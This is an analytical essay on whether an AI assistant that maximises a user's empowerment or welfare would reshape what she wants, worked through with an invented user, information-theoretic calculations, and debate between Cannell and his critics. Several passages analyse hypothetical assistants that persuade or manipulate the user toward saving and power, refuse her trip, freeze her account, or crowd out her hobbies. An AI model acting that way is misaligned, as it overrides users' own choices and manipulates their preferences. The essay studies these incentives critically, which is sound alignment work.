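# Would an AI that maximises a person's empowerment or welfare change what that person wants?

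## What it means to maximise someone's empowerment or welfare

The usual standard for whether an AI assistant's actions help a person is what that person asks for or seems to want. But requests leave a lot out, and people misjudge what will suit them, act against their own plans and change their minds. Some researchers have therefore proposed that the AI should maximise the person's empowerment, meaning how much their possible actions can influence the future, because this standard does not depend on reading the person's wishes correctly. Another possible standard, with a longer history in moral philosophy, is the person's welfare, meaning how well their life goes for them. Both proposals concern AI that works as its designers intended, for someone's benefit. The dispute is over how such an AI would affect what the person wants.

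Ana, an invented user, has a full-time job, saves part of her salary each month, and plays the cello badly, for pleasure, on Tuesday and Thursday evenings. She gives an AI assistant access to her calendar, bank account and messages so that it can book things, move money, answer mail and make suggestions. Its developers have told it to maximise her empowerment in one version of the example and her welfare in the other, and nobody has told it anything about the cello.

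### Measuring power in bits

Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, who worked on simulated creatures, introduced the technical notion of empowerment in *Empowerment* (2005). They wanted one goal that would suit any creature, so that programmers would not have to design a new goal for each task. They saw sugar around a bacterium, rank in a troop of chimpanzees and money in a bank account as alike, since each gives the creature more options. Counting the available actions would not measure those options, because several actions may have the same result and one action may have several possible results.

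Their solution borrows from the mathematics of communication. Treat Ana's action as a message, and the later state of her world as what arrives at the other end. If an onlooker who saw only the later state could work out exactly what she had done, her action left a clear mark. If things would have looked the same whatever she did, it left none. Mutual information puts a number on that mark. It is the uncertainty about the later state before the onlooker knows what Ana did, minus the uncertainty that remains afterwards:

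I(A; S) = H(S) − H(S | A)

Here A is the action, S is the later state, and H is uncertainty in bits. One bit is the uncertainty in a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. Empowerment is the largest value of I(A; S) over all the ways Ana could assign probabilities to her actions.

The formula is simpler when each action has only one possible outcome. The second term is then zero, and the first is largest when all the reachable outcomes are equally likely. Empowerment is therefore the base-2 logarithm of the number of distinct reachable outcomes, as Salge, Glackin and Polani show in *Empowerment* (2013). Suppose that over the next year Ana can keep her job or leave it, stay in her city or move, and go on renting or buy a flat. If every combination is open to her, she has 8 reachable outcomes and 3 bits of empowerment. A contract that tied her to the city would leave her with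 4 outcomes and 2 bits. An assistant that helped her reach 16 outcomes instead of 8 would raise her empowerment to 4 bits.

Empowerment is lower when chance affects the outcome. If Ana chooses between two courses and gets her choice nine times in ten and the other course the rest of the time, she has about 0.53 bits of empowerment, compared with 1 bit if she always got her choice. If a coin toss decides her course whatever she chooses, she has none.

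Empowerment also counts only outcomes that differ from one another. *AvE* (Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2020) describes a robot that controls four doors around a person. One door is too small for the person to pass through, and two of the others lead to the same place, so opening all four gives the person no more empowerment than opening two. The designer partly decides which outcomes count as the same. Klyubin and his co-authors counted only differences that the agent can perceive through its own sensors, while many later researchers count differences in the state of the world, whether or not anyone notices them.

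The designer must also specify how far ahead the assistant looks. Ana's savings hardly affect what she can do in the next hour, but over thirty years they may determine whether she can retire early, retrain or support a relative. Two empowerment-maximising assistants that differ only in this setting can therefore disagree about whether her savings are central or almost irrelevant.

The measure does not weight options by how much they matter. Ten independent light switches give 1,024 combinations, or 10 bits, while Ana's choices about job, city and home give 3 bits. Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, prove more generally that an assistant that maximises empowerment can prefer an interface with wide influence over things irrelevant to every goal a person might hold to one that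 would let the person attain all those goals. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, base their alternative measure on attainable goals for this reason.

Salge and his co-authors use the example of a corkscrew to explain why one might maximise empowerment. Most people would rather own a corkscrew than not, even if they have no bottle to open and haven't worked out when they might need it, because they prefer to be prepared. Empowerment is meant as a proxy for that preparedness, which means a measurable quantity that an AI maximises in place of what is really valued. Such a proxy is attractive for an assistant that does not know what Ana will want in ten years.

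### From one's own power to another person's

In the original work, the agent raised its own empowerment. The same formula can be applied to someone else with a small change. The AI still chooses its own actions, but it scores them by the capacity of the channel from the other person's actions to that person's later states.

In *Intrinsically Motivated General Companion NPCs via Coupled Empowerment Maximisation* (2016), Guckelsberger, Salge and Colton had a computer-controlled companion in a dungeon game maximise a weighted combination of three quantities: the player's empowerment (0.5), its own empowerment (0.2), and its influence on what the player perceives (0.3). The companion had no explicit instruction to protect the player. But a dead player can do nothing, so a fatal shot would reduce the player's empowerment to zero. The companion therefore scored highest in positions where it could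 shoot the attacker or take the bullet itself.

A year later Salge and Polani (2017), in *Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics*, applied the idea to robots. In one of their simulations, a laser beam that doesn't harm the robot blocks a person's way. The person's empowerment is highest when the robot stands in the beam, because the person can then walk past. The robot needs no information about where the person is going, or whether they mean to go anywhere. Salge and Polani said they were not offering a complete account of ethical behaviour for robots. Du and Tiomkin's group then moved from simulated people to real ones, using a cruder stand-in for empowerment that was quick enough to compute. Jacob Cannell's *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need* (2022) makes the broadest claim, that a safe AI need not learn human values in detail if it simply empowers people.

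### What a person could do and what they do

Because the definition takes a maximum, empowerment in the original sense measures Ana's situation, not her conduct. Salge and Polani give the example of an agent that may prefer to be at the edge of a cliff, where it could jump, even if it never does, because the score depends on having the option. Similarly, Ana's 3 bits stay at 3 if she never considers moving or leaving her job.

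In *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024), Myers and colleagues define a different kind of measure, effective empowerment, based on what people actually do. At each moment, they take the mutual information between the person's present action and a sampled future state, while both the person and the AI behave as they actually do. They then add these amounts up over time, with less weight on later moments. They use actual behaviour partly because an AI can observe only that, and not every policy the person might have followed. They also argue that the measure directs help towards states people want to reach, instead of all states.

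The influence a person could exercise can differ greatly from the influence she actually exercises. In a simplified example, Ana can reach 8 outcomes but in practice picks between only two of them, with equal probability, so the influence she actually exercises is 1 bit. If she always does the same thing, it is 0. For instance, she plays the cello every Tuesday evening without fail, so her action at that time never varies and carries no information. An evening she would not give up therefore adds nothing to the score at that moment, while one on which she wavered between the cello, a course and overtime could add more than a bit.

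The choice of measure therefore affects what an assistant could gain by influencing Ana. Under the potential measure, her present habits do not affect the score for her present situation, though they may affect which situations she reaches later. Under the effective measure, the score depends partly on her behaviour, so changing her behaviour can raise it even if her opportunities stay the same. Different measures of power also do not reliably rank situations the same way. Actual influence can never exceed potential influence, but when Ruiz-Serra and colleagues compared empowerment with measures tied to people's goals in small, randomly generated worlds, the measures agreed on the best situation about half the time.

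### Three accounts of welfare

Empowerment has a formula, with several rival versions, but welfare has no agreed definition. In philosophy it means what is ultimately good for a person, rather than what is useful for getting something else. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* entry notes that some philosophers have challenged the notion itself. An empowerment-maximising assistant values Ana's savings for the options they bring, whether or not she ever spends them. For a welfare theorist, however, wealth is a means to something else, as the Happier Lives Institute's *The philosophy of wellbeing* (2025) puts it, so money that never leads to anything good for Ana has done nothing for her welfare.

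The usual division of welfare theories into three families owes much to Parfit's *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best* (1984). On hedonistic theories, the best life for someone is the one in which they are happiest. Ana's Tuesday evening is therefore only as good for her as it feels. Her wrong notes make it worse only if they bother her, and watching television instead would be better for her if it felt better.

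Desire-fulfilment theories hold that a person's life goes well to the extent that they get what they want over the whole of it. A desire is fulfilled when the thing desired comes about, even if the person feels no satisfaction. If Ana wants to play the cello, playing it is good for her, even on evenings when she ends up frustrated. If she stopped wanting to play, she would no longer have that reason to do it. An AI working to this standard could therefore close the gap between what she wants and what she has either by helping her get what she wants or by changing what she wants.

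According to objective list theories, some things are good for people whether or not they want them, and others are bad whether or not they want to avoid them. The good things typically include friendship, knowledge and achievement. Playing the cello adds a lot to Ana's welfare if the list includes play or making music, but little if achievement is the only relevant entry.

An AI cannot observe welfare directly under any of these accounts. In practice, a welfare-maximising assistant would have to maximise a proxy that its developers give it, such as Ana's mood ratings, the share of her stated wants that she has satisfied, or a score for each item on a list.

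### Four ways to stop playing the cello

Suppose Ana no longer plays after two years with the assistant. This could have happened in several ways, and people who argue about whether AI "changes what people want" often have different ones in mind.

Her aims may have changed. She used to care about playing for its own sake and now she does not.

Ana's discount rate may have changed instead. This is the yearly rate at which she gives less weight to outcomes further in the future. At 5 per cent, a benefit twenty years away counts for about 38 per cent of the same benefit today, and at 1 per cent it counts for about 82 per cent. If her rate fell from 5 to 1 per cent, she could love the cello as much as before and still decide to spend her Tuesdays earning overtime for her pension.

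Or the assistant may have changed her beliefs. It convinces her, correctly or not, that her pension will fall short, and she acts on that belief while her aims and patience stay the same. If the information is true, most people would call this good advice.

Alternatively, only her habits may have changed. The assistant fills a few Tuesdays with useful appointments, she leaves the cello in its case, and after some months she no longer thinks of taking it out. If someone asked, she would say she still likes to play.

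Preference modification means any change in what a person wants that an AI's actions cause, whether intended or not. A change of aims counts. A change of discount rate also counts, because Ana would then want a different balance between this year and later years, even though she still cares about the same things. New beliefs and habits don't count in themselves, but either may lead to new aims. The distinction between aims and discount rate matters most for what follows, because a defender of empowerment can concede that an AI might make people more patient and still deny that it would change their long-term aims.

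### The questions in dispute

Any assistant that gives advice will change its user a little, as any friend does. The dispute about reshaping is over a stronger claim, that the objective itself creates an influence incentive. This means that every best plan makes Ana's preferences develop differently from how they would have without the AI. The answer may differ between empowerment and welfare, and between versions of each.

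Crowding out is the loss of a valued activity because time or money goes to activities that score better on the proxy. It can happen even if Ana's preferences never change. Playing the cello badly earns her no money or promotions, and much of its worth to her is hard to measure. Whether an assistant would crowd it out depends on what the proxy omits and on whether rest and play indirectly raise the score.

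The remaining dispute is whether a later self can regain an activity, an ability or a preference that an earlier self lost. Ana at sixty could buy another cello in an afternoon, but regaining her old skill would take years, and the people she used to play with may have moved away. If she no longer wanted to play, she would have no reason to start again.

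## The case that empowering people leaves their aims alone

An AI that works from a description of what Ana wants has to get that description right and keep it right for as long as it serves her. In *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need*, Cannell argues that this is hopeless over long periods. Human values are complicated and drift, so a small error in the AI's model of them grows the further ahead it plans. An AI that locked in a mistaken or outdated model could do great harm. The best forecast of what Ana will want in fifty years is a wide spread of possible aims.

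Cannell answers with the convergence argument, the claim that over long horizons most goals require the same first steps, namely gaining power and keeping options open. At seventy, Ana may want to sail, found a school or help raise her grandchildren. Money, health, knowledge and friends will help with any of these, so the AI can start on those without knowing which she will want. He also draws support from evolution. People reproduce decades after birth, roughly 100 billion cycles of the brain's fastest rhythms by his count, and no brain can plan directly for a goal that distant. Natural selection therefore produced creatures that pursue power in the meantime. He infers that much of what people value, including curiosity and status, grew out of that pursuit.

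He also presents the idea as a form of the golden rule. The AI does for Ana what she would want it to do if she were selfish "or sufficiently long-termist". That condition means the AI acts on the wishes of a more patient Ana than the one who owns the cello.

### Plans at a discount rate near zero

In the comments under his essay, Cannell put the claim into a formula. Let V(w_t) be how good the world is at time t by Ana's own lights, and P(w_t) how much power she has then. Each is multiplied by β^t, where β is a discount factor a little below 1. A discount rate of 5 per cent a year corresponds to a β of about 0.95, and as the rate falls to zero, β rises to 1. Let f be a planner that takes the total score and returns the best plan. Then:

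lim(β→1) f( Σ β^t P(w_t) ) ≈ f( Σ β^t V(w_t) )

The formula means that as the discount rate falls to zero, the plan that maximises Ana's power becomes the same as the plan that maximises what she truly values. Cannell calls this plan a "convergent golden path". He believes that the formula holds for a wide class of values, and that people's actual discount rates may be low enough for it to apply. He appeals to existing theorems about convergence rather than deriving the formula. He accepts exceptions, such as a person who wants to die.

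### Why the AI would have no use for new aims

Empowerment measures what Ana can bring about. If she gave up sailing for the school, she could still bring about the same things, so the AI would gain nothing by causing the switch. When a commenter, Charlie Steiner, objected that such an AI would prefer people to want power for its own sake, Cannell replied that it "has no incentive to change your long term utility function". In this report's terms, he denies that the AI has an influence incentive over long-term aims.

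He adds that an AI more capable than any human could earn money for Ana much more easily than it could turn her into someone who earns more. Its objective would also include giving her power over the AI itself, which would give her a way to object.

Cannell argues separately that an AI measuring one person's empowerment over time will preserve that person's identity as a matter of course. To work out how much power Ana will have in 2050, the AI must find her in its forecast of that year. If she has died, or someone else has in effect taken her place, her score from then on is zero. How much this protects her depends on how the AI recognises her. A test for the same body and memories would accept an Ana with entirely new aims, while a test for continuity of character might not. Cannell admits that identifying the right agent is much of the challenge, though he notes that a selfish AI would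 have to solve the same problem for itself.

The argument from indifference works best for potential empowerment, which ignores Ana's inclinations. But Cannell does not want to use the raw measure, which would count everyone as rich because some sequence of keystrokes would give anyone control of billions of dollars in cryptocurrency. He would count only the states a person could realistically reach, given a model of how she thinks. This correction is sensible, but it makes the score depend on Ana's mind. If the score depends on what she is likely to work out or attempt, an Ana who spends her Tuesdays studying markets may score higher than one with the same savings who plays the cello.

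An AI that is indifferent to a person's aims also has no reason to protect them. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, notes that the usual lists of convergent goals include keeping one's final goals as they are. An agent that wants more paperclips will probably get fewer if somebody makes it want the opposite. If Ana were looking after her own long-term interests, she would guard her aims for the same reason. An AI that maximised her empowerment would not, because its score would be the same whether her old aims survived or not. Although it would have no reason to attack her aims, it would have no reason to avoid something that raised her power and happened to wear them away.

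### What Cannell concedes

Cannell accepts that an empowering AI might change people. He expects that it would at first gain most from improving itself, but he describes using clever words to steer people towards power as "fairly low hanging fruit". Later, people's own minds might become what limits their power, and the AI would then try to change those minds. He thinks this would matter mostly after uploading (transferring a person's mind to a computer), because until then the AI could do the hard work more easily itself. He grants that optimising for empowerment alone might eventually strip away some human values, though not most of them. He relies on the convergence argument to expect that changes to people's minds would be in their long-term interest, so any doubts about that argument apply here too.

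His most important concession is that the AI "may have an incentive to change your discount rate to match its own", which would change how patient you are. He treats this as minor compared with a change of aims. But a fall in Ana's rate from 5 to 1 per cent could be enough to make her swap the cello for overtime every Tuesday, even if none of her long-term aims changed.

The limit formula does not cover a patient AI serving an impatient person, because it uses the same β on both sides, comparing a patient plan for power with a patient plan for Ana's values. Cannell's partial defence is that people discount the future because they are uncertain about it, so they will become more patient as they learn to foresee and steer it. This works if Ana discounts her pension because she may not live to draw it, since better information about her health will change her beliefs and she will adjust. But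 if she simply cares more about this year than about a year two decades away, no forecast will make her more patient, and the AI would have to change what she wants.

Cannell includes "almost" in the title because an AI that maximised only long-term empowerment would always rather Ana kept $100 than spent it on a good dinner. He would therefore have the AI learn people's short-term values separately, which he argues are much easier to model, and use empowerment for the long term. He also considers giving the AI the person's own discount rate, but warns that going too far in that direction breaks the convergence. Somebody must then decide where the short term ends. A commenter pointed out that too near a horizon would make the AI short-sighted, while with too distant a horizon it would never let Ana spend anything.

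### What the power-seeking theorems prove

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) proved the theorems most relevant to the convergence argument in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. They studied simplified worlds with a finite number of states, where an agent's reward depends on its state. They defined the power of a state as how well an agent starting there could do on average across many possible goals. For example, if each state has a random reward between 0 and 1, an agent stuck in one state forever can expect 1/2. An agent that can choose the better of two states and stay there can expect 2/3, and one that can choose the best of three can expect 3/4.

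Turner and colleagues define what "most goals" favour by taking any assignment of rewards to states and shuffling which state gets which reward. If the futures one action opens up include a copy of all those another opens up, with the states relabelled, then the first action is optimal in at least as many of the shuffled versions as the second, under conditions on which states the agent can reach by other routes. This holds at every discount rate, but exact copies are rare. They prove a more widely applicable result for agents that care only about their average reward in the very long run, which is the case where the discount rate has fallen to zero. Such agents' optimal plans tend to end up in whichever region offers more ways to settle into a long-run pattern. In the video game Pac-Man, death leads to a single final screen while survival leaves thousands of other possibilities open, so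 most reward assignments favour staying alive.

These results support part of what Cannell says, but they assume that the agent behaves optimally. Turner and colleagues caution that learned behaviour is rarely optimal and that many real tasks hide part of the state from the agent. The theorems also hold the agent's goal fixed, so they cannot show what happens when somebody else can alter it. Their kind of power is different from empowerment measured in bits. Turner and colleagues construct two small worlds that give equal empowerment at every horizon, although the agent can choose its middle and final states independently in only one of them.

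They also prove that seeking power can be a detour. In their example, one road leads to a place from which the agent can reach three endings, and the other leads to a place from which it can reach only two of them. The first place has more power, 3/4 against 2/3. Yet the second road is optimal for two-thirds of randomly drawn goals, even as the discount rate goes to zero. Taking the first road would only delay an agent with one of those goals, provided it then left for the ending it wanted.

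In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) argues against the method of counting states. He imagines replacing the state in which an agent is switched off with "Dreamland", a large network of connected states that the agent can never leave. Each state is some harmless internal process, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is big enough, the theorems imply that most reward assignments favour entering it. A defender could accept that conclusion, or could reply that a sensible agent would see that all the states in Dreamland are much alike, in which case counting states was a poor guide from the start. The light switches raise the same difficulty for an assistant that counts Ana's options.

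Thorstad also argues that shuffling an agent's values reveals little about how that agent will behave. He would rather help an old lady across the street than rob her, and he is no more likely to rob anyone because a shuffled version of him would prefer to. This is a good objection to predictions about AI systems, but it is weaker against Cannell, who needs the shuffling only to represent an AI's ignorance of what people will want. Still, Ana's assistant reads her messages and sees her bank statements, and the more it knows about her, the less reason it has to treat what she wants as random.

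### Eight cities and no single ranking

Tarsney gives the convergence argument its most general form. He drops the assumption that an agent collects rewards state by state, and asks what an agent with randomly generated values would choose in any finite decision. If one position lets the agent do everything that another does, and extends the range of possible outcomes in every direction, then any agent that isn't indifferent between all outcomes will almost certainly choose it. All-purpose resources such as money come close to giving this advantage, but most real choices open some possibilities and close others.

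For those choices, Tarsney proves that there is no complete ranking of positions by power that agents with unknown goals will tend to follow. His proof compares two kinds of control, illustrated here by Ana's next move. She could move to any of eight cities, and chance will largely decide which. With a veto, she can rule out one city, leaving the other seven equally likely. With a boost, she can give one city a 30 per cent chance, leaving each of the others with 10 per cent.

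Whether the veto or the boost is better for Ana depends on what she wants. If she would be happy anywhere except one city, the veto guarantees a good result, while the boost gives her only a 90 per cent chance of one. If she cares only about living in one particular city, the boost gives her a 30 per cent chance and the veto about 14 per cent. The empowerment formula scores the veto at about 0.19 bits and the boost at about 0.15 in both cases, so an assistant that maximised bits would always choose the veto. In the second case, that would leave her with less than half the chance the boost would have given her of living in the city she wants.

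The disagreement shrinks when power is nearly absolute. Almost anyone would want the power to bring about nearly any outcome with near certainty, and Tarsney thinks convergence is most informative about agents with a real chance of getting it. But he notes that in a world of many competing powers, pursuing power can close off options such as a quiet private life.

*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* proves a theorem about helping someone else. It shows that, over a long enough horizon, raising a person's effective empowerment sets a lower bound on the reward that the person can expect on average. The proof assumes that the person's possible goals are spread evenly over all states, that every state is reachable, and that the person chooses better actions more often than worse ones. This is the closest result to a proof of what Cannell needs, but a lower bound on an average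 is much weaker than a match between plans, because Ana could still do badly with her particular goals.

### A ticket for any of eight trips

Suppose Ana has a ticket for one trip to any of eight places. While she holds it, it gives her eight reachable outcomes, or 3 bits of potential empowerment. After she uses it, it gives her 0 bits. An assistant that maximised her potential empowerment and considered only the ticket would never let her travel.

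A lower discount rate makes this worse. Each year that Ana begins with the ticket in hand counts for 3 bits. If she keeps the ticket for ever, the discounted total is 63 bits at a rate of 5 per cent and 303 bits at 1 per cent. If she travels this year, she gets only the first 3. If she would enjoy the trip equally whenever she took it, then at any discount rate above zero her best plan by her own values is to go now, while the assistant's best plan is for her to keep the ticket.

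The two plans agreed while she was saving up for the ticket. Gaining power is a useful step towards most goals, just as people with very different destinations all do well to get a ticket first. That doesn't mean maximising power serves most goals, because each of those people must eventually give up the other seven trips to take the one they want.

Mathematicians have proved something close to the golden path. Trélat and Zuazua (2025), in *Turnpike in optimal control and beyond*, survey results showing that, for a wide class of long planning problems, the best path spends most of its time near one steady state, wherever it begins and ends. The results are named after the American word for a toll motorway, because drivers with different destinations may share the motorway for most of the journey. They differ from the golden path in two ways that matter for Cannell. In the classical theorem,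 as *The turnpike theorems for Markov games* (2012) explains, the best path leaves the steady state in the final periods to reach its own end point, whereas an AI that maximises power has no reason to leave. The theorem also varies only where the path starts and finishes. If two people differ in what they value along the way, such as an evening of music every week, their best paths may stay near different steady states.

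An assistant that scored effective empowerment, the influence Ana actually exercises, would treat the ticket differently. It would get 0 bits if she stayed at home and 3 bits if she picked a destination at random, so it would have a reason to let her go. But if she has always wanted to see Lisbon and chooses it without hesitation, the trip also scores 0 bits, like the cello evening she never misses.

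### Is spending only conversion?

Cannell responds to examples like the ticket by arguing that when people seem to spend power, they are mostly converting it from one kind to another. Money spent on an evening with friends, for example, becomes social power. A commenter had mentioned tourists who pay for a deep-sea submarine trip, during which they can do very little. Cannell first classed this as spending, along with expensive meals, but later counted it as conversion because the tourists return with knowledge and a good story. He accepts that some cases are pure spending, such as an expensive meal eaten alone at home.

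This reply covers many ordinary cases. People often gain friends, skills or health from things they do for pleasure, and an assistant that counted only Ana's bank balance would measure her power badly. But the assistant will still refuse a trip that brings back less power than it uses up. If Lisbon gave Ana new friends worth 1 bit, the ticket would still be worth more unused. Nobody has measured how much power people gain from such spending compared with what they give up, so the claim that most spending returns at least as much power as it uses is a guess.

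Even when the trip would increase Ana's power overall, the assistant approves it for a reason that is not hers. If a trade fair in Frankfurt would bring her contacts worth 4 bits, it would send her there, though she wanted Lisbon for the sea. Her ageing doesn't solve the problem either. Cannell points out that death limits how far ahead a person's power can count. Ana therefore loses less power by using the ticket as the years run out, but the loss only falls towards zero. On the last day the assistant would be indifferent to whether Ana went, unless it had learned, separately from any measure of her power, that she would like to see Lisbon.

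## The case that an empowering AI would want people to want power

An assistant that scores higher while Ana keeps her ticket could refuse to book the trip or talk her out of wanting to go. Cannell's critics argue that an AI built to maximise a person's empowerment would have a lasting reason to try persuasion, and that people would eventually want power for its own sake. They say such an AI "wants" something if it would raise the AI's score.

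### Rivers that lead to one ocean

In the comments under *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need*, Charlie Steiner compares a person's changing values to water running downhill. The direction of the slope shifts along the way, just as each change in a person alters which further changes they would welcome. Some water soon settles in a pond, and some joins a river and reaches the ocean. The ocean is strange and far away, but Steiner worries more that so many rivers lead to it, because water that gets there keeps no trace of where it started.

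The ocean stands for wanting power for its own sake. Cannell trusts power as a target because it helps with nearly every goal. For the same reason, an AI that promoted it would push very different people in the same direction. Steiner says he would end up the same whether he began as a human, a sadist or an agent that cares only about making paperclips.

Cannell replied that people would become less alike, because the future keeps branching and the best path to power differs from one person to the next. He added that natural selection favours reproductive success in all organisms, yet they have not all turned out alike. He is right that the paths differ, since a sailor and a head teacher need different skills and different allies. But Steiner's complaint is about what people would still care about at the end of those paths. The comparison with evolution is also not very reassuring. Selection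 is slow and acts only through genes, so it has left people with plenty of wants that do little for reproduction. An AI that could change wants directly would leave fewer wants that do little for power.

Steiner compares Cannell's mistake to one he attributes to the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, who held that an AI could arrive at human values by seeking surprisingly compressible data. Music can be compressed because it has patterns, but a machine looking for the most surprisingly compressible data would not produce music. Likewise, friendship gives people more power than loneliness does, but a search for the most power would not necessarily arrive at friendship.

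### Cashing in

Steven Byrnes, who studies the safety of AI modelled on the brain, sets out the objection most fully in *My take on Jacob Cannell’s take on AGI safety* (2022). He distinguishes the things people value as ends, such as truth, beauty, love and fun, from the power they gather to get them. An AI that maximises people's future power would help them gather it but oppose their using it up to get what they value. It would score higher if they never used up their power this way, so it would also score higher if they never wanted to.

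Byrnes imagines a system of automatic contracts that manages cooperation and trade better than trust and friendship do. An AI could set up the contracts and remove people's feelings of friendship, which might leave them with more power than before, but Byrnes would still count it as a loss. Cannell thinks his design would avoid this because of three additions to the empowerment measure: a learned model of people's short-term values, a cautious idea of what counts as "humanity", and control over how heavily the AI discounts the future.

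In a comment on Cannell's essay, Byrnes compared two scenarios. In the first, the AI gathers resources on Monday and gives them to a person on Tuesday to use for the rest of their life. In the second, the AI brainwashes the person on Monday into being more power-hungry, and from Tuesday onwards the person gathers more resources unaided. Byrnes called the first good and the second bad, but he could not see how the empowerment formula would distinguish between them. The formula can't do so if both scenarios leave the person able to reach the same outcomes.

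### Giving up power on purpose

Stephen Zhao, another commenter, argued that people sometimes want to commit themselves to a decision and its consequences, even when that means giving up their other options. His examples were the submarine trip and an environmentalist who lets fellow protesters tie her to a tree.

Cannell's reply about conversion partly answers this. The protester gives up freedom of movement to gain influence over the people with chainsaws, and she gains it because she can't walk away. An assistant with a good enough forecast would count that influence. But she might think the protest worth making even if it had no chance of working, and then the assistant would count only her loss of freedom.

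Zhao considered giving the AI two modes, one that empowers a person and one that helps with a particular goal, and a component that detects when the person means to commit to a goal. He expected trouble with this design. One difficulty is that if the score in the empowering mode includes what happens after the switch to the helping mode, the AI scores higher whenever the person means to commit less often.

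The commenter JenniferRM raised the most serious case, a person who decides after several centuries of full life that she wants to die. Cannell agreed that an AI maximising only this person's empowerment would never want her to give up. He counts this in the AI's favour because he thinks nearly everyone who wants to die would choose relief from suffering instead if they could. JenniferRM's objection would stand without this case, because the AI would also disfavour any choice that left the person with slightly less power than the maximum. She thought that having to overpower the AI or bargain with it to make such a choice would already be a failure.

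### Where Ana's wants enter the score

Cannell's claim that the AI has no reason to change what a person wants is correct if potential empowerment is measured only once. Suppose Ana must decide today whether to save her bonus or spend it. She will have 16 options tomorrow (4 bits) if she saves it, but only 2 (1 bit) if she spends it. She can do either today, so her preference doesn't change how many options she has today.

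How many bits she has tomorrow depends on what she does today, which depends on what she wants. If she spends with probability 0.6, the assistant expects her to have 0.4 × 4 + 0.6 × 1 = 2.2 bits tomorrow. Her wants therefore matter to an assistant that plans ahead, even though its objective doesn't mention them.

It can raise the score by persuading her to spend less often, by doubling the options she will have in either case, or by doing both:

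| What the assistant does | Options if she saves | Options if she spends | Chance that she spends | Expected score tomorrow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 16 | 2 | 0.6 | 2.2 bits |
| Persuades her | 16 | 2 | 0.1 | 3.7 bits |
| Doubles her options | 32 | 4 | 0.6 | 3.2 bits |
| Does both | 32 | 4 | 0.1 | 4.7 bits |

If both are possible and persuasion costs nothing, every best plan includes it. That is an influence incentive.

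The assistant could also freeze her account, which would guarantee 4 bits tomorrow. But suppose it adds today's score to tomorrow's. Today's choice between saving and spending is worth 1 bit, which she would lose if the account were frozen. Freezing would then score 4 in total, persuasion 4.7 and leaving her alone 3.2. So the assistant has a reason to leave Ana free to spend but persuade her to do so rarely.

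The example doesn't yet show that Ana would come to want power as an end. If she saves because she hopes to found a school, she scores just as well tomorrow as she would if she simply loved having savings. Her score is lower only later, once she spends the savings on the school. Anyone who saves for some further purpose eventually has to spend, while someone who loves power for its own sake never does. Over a long enough period, then, the kind of person Steiner describes scores highest.

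A measure of what Ana actually does depends on her wants even within a single day. Suppose that tomorrow she will choose evenly among whatever options she has. Her choice today carries 0.97 bits if she spends with probability 0.6, but only 0.47 bits if she spends with probability 0.1, because she is more predictable. Persuading her to move from 0.6 to 0.1 therefore loses half a bit today and gains 1.5 bits tomorrow. The total is highest when she spends about one time in nine, so this assistant would leave her some desire to spend. If she were instead certain to play the cello tomorrow whatever her options, her actual influence tomorrow would be zero, and making her less predictable could add up to 4 bits.

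An AI can also make someone's wants irrelevant without changing them. One commenter imagined putting a person in front of a box that scrambles their actions and uses the result to determine the fate of the universe. Each action would lead to a different future, so the person's influence, measured in bits, would be enormous, but they would have no idea how to use it. Steiner made a similar point when Cannell pressed him, saying that the AI has a reason to erase the effect of a person's goals on the world, and that whether it does this by changing the goals depends on its design.

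Some supporters of the approach have reached a related conclusion about their own objective. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025) proposes an AI that usually picks the actions that most increase people's ability to attain a wide variety of goals. The paper lists strategic manipulation of human beliefs as a possible side effect, but adds that the AI would do this only when it raised people's total power, so it is unclear whether the effect is undesirable. Changing Ana's beliefs does not count here as changing her preferences, but it can be enough to stop her spending. This side effect is a prediction from theory, and the paper calls for tests in large, safety-critical settings with real people.

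### Whether enriching people beats brainwashing them

Cannell responded to the two Mondays example by arguing that a very capable AI would find it easier to enrich a person than to change them. He may well be right, but the example shows the limits of his argument.

If the assistant multiplies Ana's options by the same factor whether she saves or spends, it adds the same number of bits to both outcomes. Doubling them adds 1 bit, and multiplying them by eight adds 3. Persuasion adds 1.5 bits, so an assistant that can multiply her options by more than about 2.8 for the same effort should do that first. Afterwards, persuasion would still add exactly 1.5 bits. The same would be true if Ana were a billionaire, provided that spending still removed seven-eighths of her options.

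A stronger version of Cannell's reply drops that condition. Suppose the assistant gives Ana 1,000 extra options whatever she does. She will have 1,016 if she saves and 1,002 if she spends, a difference of about 0.02 bits. Persuading her is now worth only 0.01 bits. Buying dinner barely reduces a very rich person's power, so an AI that made everyone that rich would gain little by talking them out of it. But people's spending tends to grow with their means. If Ana took up ocean racing or gave most of her fortune away, the difference would grow again.

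Even a gain of 0.01 bits is a reason to persuade her if persuasion has no drawback for the AI. Whether it has one is an empirical question, though Cannell expects persuasion to be easy. A designer could discourage influence by subtracting from the AI's score for it. In the original example, subtracting more than 1.5 bits for persuading Ana would be enough to stop it. Cannell's reply is therefore good evidence about what an AI would do first, and it makes it unlikely that the AI would start with crude brainwashing. But the incentive to influence people goes away only if the drawbacks outweigh the gain or the design prevents it.

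Shortening the AI's horizon also helps, but only partly. Heitzig and Potham's proposed objective has separate settings for how much weight the AI gives to people's later power and for how far ahead people's own goals lie. If the assistant gave tomorrow half as much weight as today, persuasion would be worth 0.75 bits instead of 1.5. It would be worth nothing only if tomorrow didn't count at all, and then the assistant would have no reason to help Ana save either.

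### A date for handing over power

Cannell also accused Byrnes of confusing power now with power later. He argued that the AI should maximise the power people have today, because it lets them achieve their long-term values afterwards. This argument has some merit. Over the next two days, Ana can reach 16 outcomes by saving and another 2 by spending. If all 18 are different, her power, measured once, today, is about 4.17 bits, whatever she is likely to choose.

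But most of an assistant's help takes time to raise a person's power. A promise to carry out Ana's instructions might do so at once, while moving money or finding her a better job can only raise her power tomorrow or next year. The assistant therefore has to score her power at that later time, and her choices in between affect the score. Byrnes argues in a footnote that an AI that always looks to people's later power would never want them to have power now and would keep postponing it, because a person who is powerful now can choose not to be powerful later, for instance by spending her money.

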